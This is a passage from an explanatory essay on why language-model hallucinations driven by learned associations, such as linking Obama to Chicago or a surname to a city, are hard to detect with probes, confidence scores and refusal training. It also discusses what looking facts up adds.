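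*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Its main example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model may therefore complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. The same association gives a true answer if the question is where he taught law. (The paper's own example of a true answer, that he studied in Chicago, is wrong.) By contrast, a model that knows nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland.

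### Blocking attention to the subject

To measure how much an answer depends on the subject, Cheang and colleagues stop the model from attending to the subject's name when it predicts the answer. They then compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens before blocking (P) and after it (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits, runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. If only Chicago and Honolulu were possible, and blocking Obama's name lowered the probability of Chicago from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence would be 0.53. If only Portland and one other city were possible, and blocking Brenda Johnston's name lowered the probability of Portland from 0.5 to 0.4, the divergence would be 0.007.

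The team used the average divergence for correct answers as a threshold. They classed false answers above the threshold as associated hallucinations and those below it as unassociated. Of Llama's 8,787 false answers, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

The threshold is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it and depend on the subject less than every associated error does. This threshold is a choice, and a lower one would relabel some unassociated errors as associated. Those errors depend on the subject less than the current associated errors do, so adding them would probably make the associated group easier to detect and narrow the gap between the two groups.

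Associated errors also differ from overgeneralisation errors. The link between Obama and Chicago is a fact about one man, not a pattern that holds for many others. An overgeneralisation such as answering "Milan" for Elena Moretti would probably count as associated too, because blocking her name also hides her surname. But the test questions ask only for fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. The team left out relations such as citizenship because a model can often guess the answer from the name, and such guesses are a typical source of overgeneralisation. The study is therefore a good test of what detectors measure, but only indirect evidence about overgeneralisation.

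### Hidden states that overlap

At the last token of the prompt, the hidden states for unassociated errors resemble one another. At layer 25 of Llama, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 among correct answers and about 0.2 among associated errors. This is probably because little information about the person reaches the last token, so the hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the question.

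The silhouette coefficient is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.40 for correct answers versus unassociated errors, and 0.00 for correct answers versus associated errors.

Detectors showed the same contrast. These are the AUROCs for distinguishing each type of error from correct answers in Llama:

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
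| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral, the probe on the last token scored 0.63 and 0.92. The contrast in the attention row arises partly because the team used attention to define the two types of error.

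In the last row, page views alone reach 0.87 without any access to the model, only 0.06 below the probe's 0.93 for unassociated errors. *PARALLAX* (2026), which re-examines high detection scores, treats an AUROC above 0.85 as a possible artefact if it is within 0.05 of a baseline that uses only the text. Page views are a different baseline, but similar caution applies to the 0.93. For associated errors, the probe leads page views by 0.21, so the hidden state does contain some useful information about them, even though the resulting detector is poor.

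Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. Among the least popular subjects, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular. Users presumably ask more about famous people than obscure ones, so a test mainly about obscure subjects would make a detector look better than it is in practice.

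### Training a model to refuse

A developer can also fine-tune a model to refuse questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that it had answered with one type of error, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions that it had answered correctly. The model refused 82% of new questions of the same type when trained on unassociated errors, but only 33% when trained on associated errors.

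The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to refuse questions on which an association had misled it than questions it had answered correctly.

This raises the share of associated errors among those that remain. Out of 1,000 questions about the most popular subjects, the original model would answer 520 correctly and make 340 unassociated and 140 associated errors. If the same refusal rates applied to these subjects, the training would leave about 367 correct answers, 61 unassociated errors and 101 associated errors. Total errors would fall from 480 to about 162, but the associated share would rise from 29% to 62%.

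### When a surname predicts the answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested a regularity that holds across many people. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They paired each surname with one value of an attribute, such as a particular birth city. Each person has the value paired with their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise a random value. At ρ = 0 the surname doesn't help predict the attribute, while at ρ = 0.9 it nearly always predicts it correctly.

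The team trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on 10,000 of these people, with 50 descriptions of each. To test detectors, they took 2,000 people from the training data and made a stranger from each by changing the middle name. They asked the models for everyone's birthplace and counted the answers about strangers as hallucinations.

As ρ rose, the models increasingly gave strangers the city that went with their surname. Because the team controlled this link in the training data, the result is good causal evidence that the regularity produced these answers. Detection also got worse. Some methods worked well at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9, including linear probes and measures based on the model's probabilities. The same happened when the team added the invented people to the training of SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model.

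Refusal training also became less effective as ρ rose. The researchers taught models to say "I don't know" about some unfamiliar people, then tested them on others. At higher ρ, the models refused less often when asked about unfamiliar people and answered fewer questions correctly about people they had learned about. In a more detailed test, nearly all of this loss of accuracy came from unnecessary refusals rather than false answers. So the models became worse at telling known people from unknown ones. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million, but this range is too narrow to show what happens in much larger models.

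An association with the wording of a question can also make errors harder to detect. When the team tied the question's template to the attribute it asked about, the AUROC of a detector based on the model's probabilities fell sharply from about 1.0.

An important objection to counting every answer about a stranger as a hallucination is that, if strangers followed the same rule as everyone else, the surname would give the right city at least 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. The test therefore measures whether a detector can distinguish memory from inference, not whether it can distinguish true inferences from false ones. No detector could do the latter from the name alone in this setup, because the exceptions are random. An internal signal could show at most that the model inferred the answer, in which case the model should say "probably".

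Obama's birthplace is a different case because a model may have stored the right answer, "Honolulu", and still output "Chicago". A detector could then, in principle, find a trace of the stored answer.

### Why generalising makes a model confident about strangers

Wang and colleagues also proved that a model's confidence can fail to reveal this kind of answer. Their proof is about kernel regression, which predicts the value for a new case from similar cases in the training data. Very wide neural networks behave approximately this way.

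As an example, let +1 stand for "born in Russia" and −1 for "born elsewhere". The further the output is from zero, the more confident the model is. Suppose that in the training data 99% of people called Petrov were born in Russia, and so were 50% of people called Miller. (The Millers are invented for contrast.) The average is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for the Petrovs and zero for the Millers. The table compares a model that generalises with one that only memorises:

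| Person | Model that generalises | Model that memorises |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov from the training data, born in Russia | +1 | +1 |
| Petrov from the training data, born elsewhere | −1 | −1 |
| New Petrov | about +0.98 | 0 |
| Miller from the training data | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| New Miller | about 0 | 0 |

A detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would flag every answer the memorising model gives about a new person, but this model can't give useful answers about new people. For the generalising model, the detector would flag the new Miller and miss the new Petrov. According to the theorem, this happens under certain technical conditions even if the model reproduces every training example exactly. With enough data, the model's output for a new case approaches the average for similar cases, so any fixed threshold below 0.98 will miss the new Petrovs.

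The proof shows that confidence doesn't separate inferred answers from remembered ones. Like the experiment, it doesn't show that many of the inferred answers are false, since 99 out of 100 new Petrovs really would be born in Russia. It also covers only the model's output. A probe on hidden states might still distinguish inferred answers from remembered ones, so the evidence against probes is experimental.

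### GPT-5 and other large models

For existing large models, Wang and colleagues could not measure such links in the training data, so like Ni and colleagues they counted Wikipedia articles instead. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ten times and took the most common answer. They then measured how often the names and terms in the question and the answer appear together:

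J = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one

If 50 articles mention both and 1,000 mention at least one, J is 0.05. The team sorted the answers into five groups by J. When J was higher, models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often. This result alone is not worrying, because correct answers also tend to appear with the subject of the question.

The detectors' scores are more informative, because they compare right and wrong answers within each group. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every method became less accurate as J rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. The team had too little access to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 to run these tests on them, so the evidence that internal detectors fail comes from the two smaller models.

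Asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. For the term "computer scientist", J was 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. This looks like overgeneralisation from computer scientists. But Adve's own name also appears more often with the wrong society (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the model may have relied on an association with her in particular. Asking the same question about other computer scientists would help to distinguish between these explanations.

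J is only a rough measure of what a model has learned. Wikipedia is a small part of the training data, and two things can appear in the same article without being closely linked. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as the subjects they cover. The surname experiments avoid these problems, but their data are artificial. The general conclusion is more credible because both approaches support it.

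Associations also mislead more recent commercial models. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described two similar scientists and added a fact that ruled out one of them. For instance, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, except that the person did not formulate special relativity. If a model answers Einstein, a common pattern has overridden a rarer condition. Across 2,925 questions and eight setups with GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% without web search. Many errors occurred even though the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately. The error rates vary widely between models, and they don't measure how easy the errors are to detect.

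### How much signal remains?

The probe scores 0.69 on associated errors (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is clearly above chance. The claim that hidden states reflect only recall and not truth is therefore too strong for these models, unless something else explains the score.

One possible explanation is the type of question. If Llama makes more associated errors about spouses than about dates of birth, a probe could score above 0.5 just by recognising questions about spouses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did. Within groups of similar questions, the advantage could have been zero. Repeating the test on associated errors separately for each relation would show whether the type of question also explains the 0.69.

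Other probes might find more. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises earlier work by Orgad and colleagues, which found that information about truth is concentrated in the answer's tokens and that a model can encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. However, the same work found that such probes transfer poorly between datasets.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) trained probes specifically on confident errors about facts the model knows. They first selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the instructions or the worked example in the prompt. The model then answered between 4% and 14% of these questions wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate.

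Moving the hidden states towards those of correct answers fixed 13% to 21% of such errors on trivia questions, compared with 5% to 7% when the model did not seem to know the fact. This supports the idea that when a model has stored the right answer, its hidden states contain information that a method can use. But the specialised probes outperformed general methods by only 1% to 5%. The study also selected errors by knowledge and confidence, so they may not all follow strong associations.

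### Removing the misleading word

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) presents a detector designed to catch errors caused by associations. Its example is a question asking whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but did not belong to the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. Both men recorded for the label, but the model may link it more strongly to Clapton.

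To measure the influence of a keyword k, the team compares the model's preference for the wrong answer with and without it:

effect of k = m(prompt) − m(prompt without k), where m = ℓ(wrong answer) − ℓ(right answer)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of an answer's probability, adjusted for its length. The average size of this effect was 0.45 for errors and 0.50 for correct answers, so a strong influence alone does not indicate an error. The model's response to removing the most influential keyword is more useful. The model often switches to the right answer if its original answer was wrong, and more often becomes undecided if the original was correct.

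The detector uses this difference and reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists where the model knew the relevant facts. The AUROC for associated errors in Llama was only 0.69, but the two tests are not comparable. The scientist questions offer two candidates, so the alternative to track is known in advance. Their misleading keyword is also separate from the rest of the question. In "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the misleading cue is the subject itself, so removing it would leave no question to answer.

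Tong and colleagues also tested whether frequency in training causes these preferences. They trained three models further on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people, varying how much more often one person in each pair appeared with a fact true of both. As the imbalance grew from none to the maximum, the shift in preference rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3, but reached only 0.06 in Llama 3.2. An association can therefore influence an answer even when the fact is true of both candidates, though the effect varies greatly between models.

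### What looking facts up adds

An outside source can correct an error that cannot be detected from the model itself. A page about Obama gives his birthplace as Honolulu, however strongly the model links him to Chicago. Outside sources can also supply a fact about a little-known person that nobody could infer from the surname.

Kim and colleagues also used their two models to compare 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. When they allowed the models to say "I don't know", detectors based on uncertainty missed 50% of the remaining confabulations, the confident errors that persist under every rewording. Among these detectors, those that used internal signals did best on confabulations. But only methods that added outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of the confabulations they detected, about 20%. That result depends on whether the added text contains the missing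 fact, so it does not estimate how well a web search would work. Kim and colleagues did not test whether these errors followed associations.

Looking facts up helps less if a detector decides when to do it. Cheang and colleagues report that, at one threshold, their probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and flagged 32% of correct answers. Take again the model that gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, with searches that give the right answer 95% of the time:

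| What the developer does | Facts looked up | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up flagged questions, if all errors are unassociated | 233 | 38 |
| Looks up flagged questions, if all errors are associated | 377 | 99 |
| Looks up every question | 1,000 | 50 |

The detector does better than looking up every answer when errors don't follow strong associations, because it avoids replacing correct answers with mistaken search results. When errors do follow strong associations, it requires more searches and leaves about half of the errors uncorrected.

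A developer could instead use the type of question to decide whether to search. Questions about birthplace or nationality, where a name can suggest an answer, would always trigger a search, even if the model is confident.
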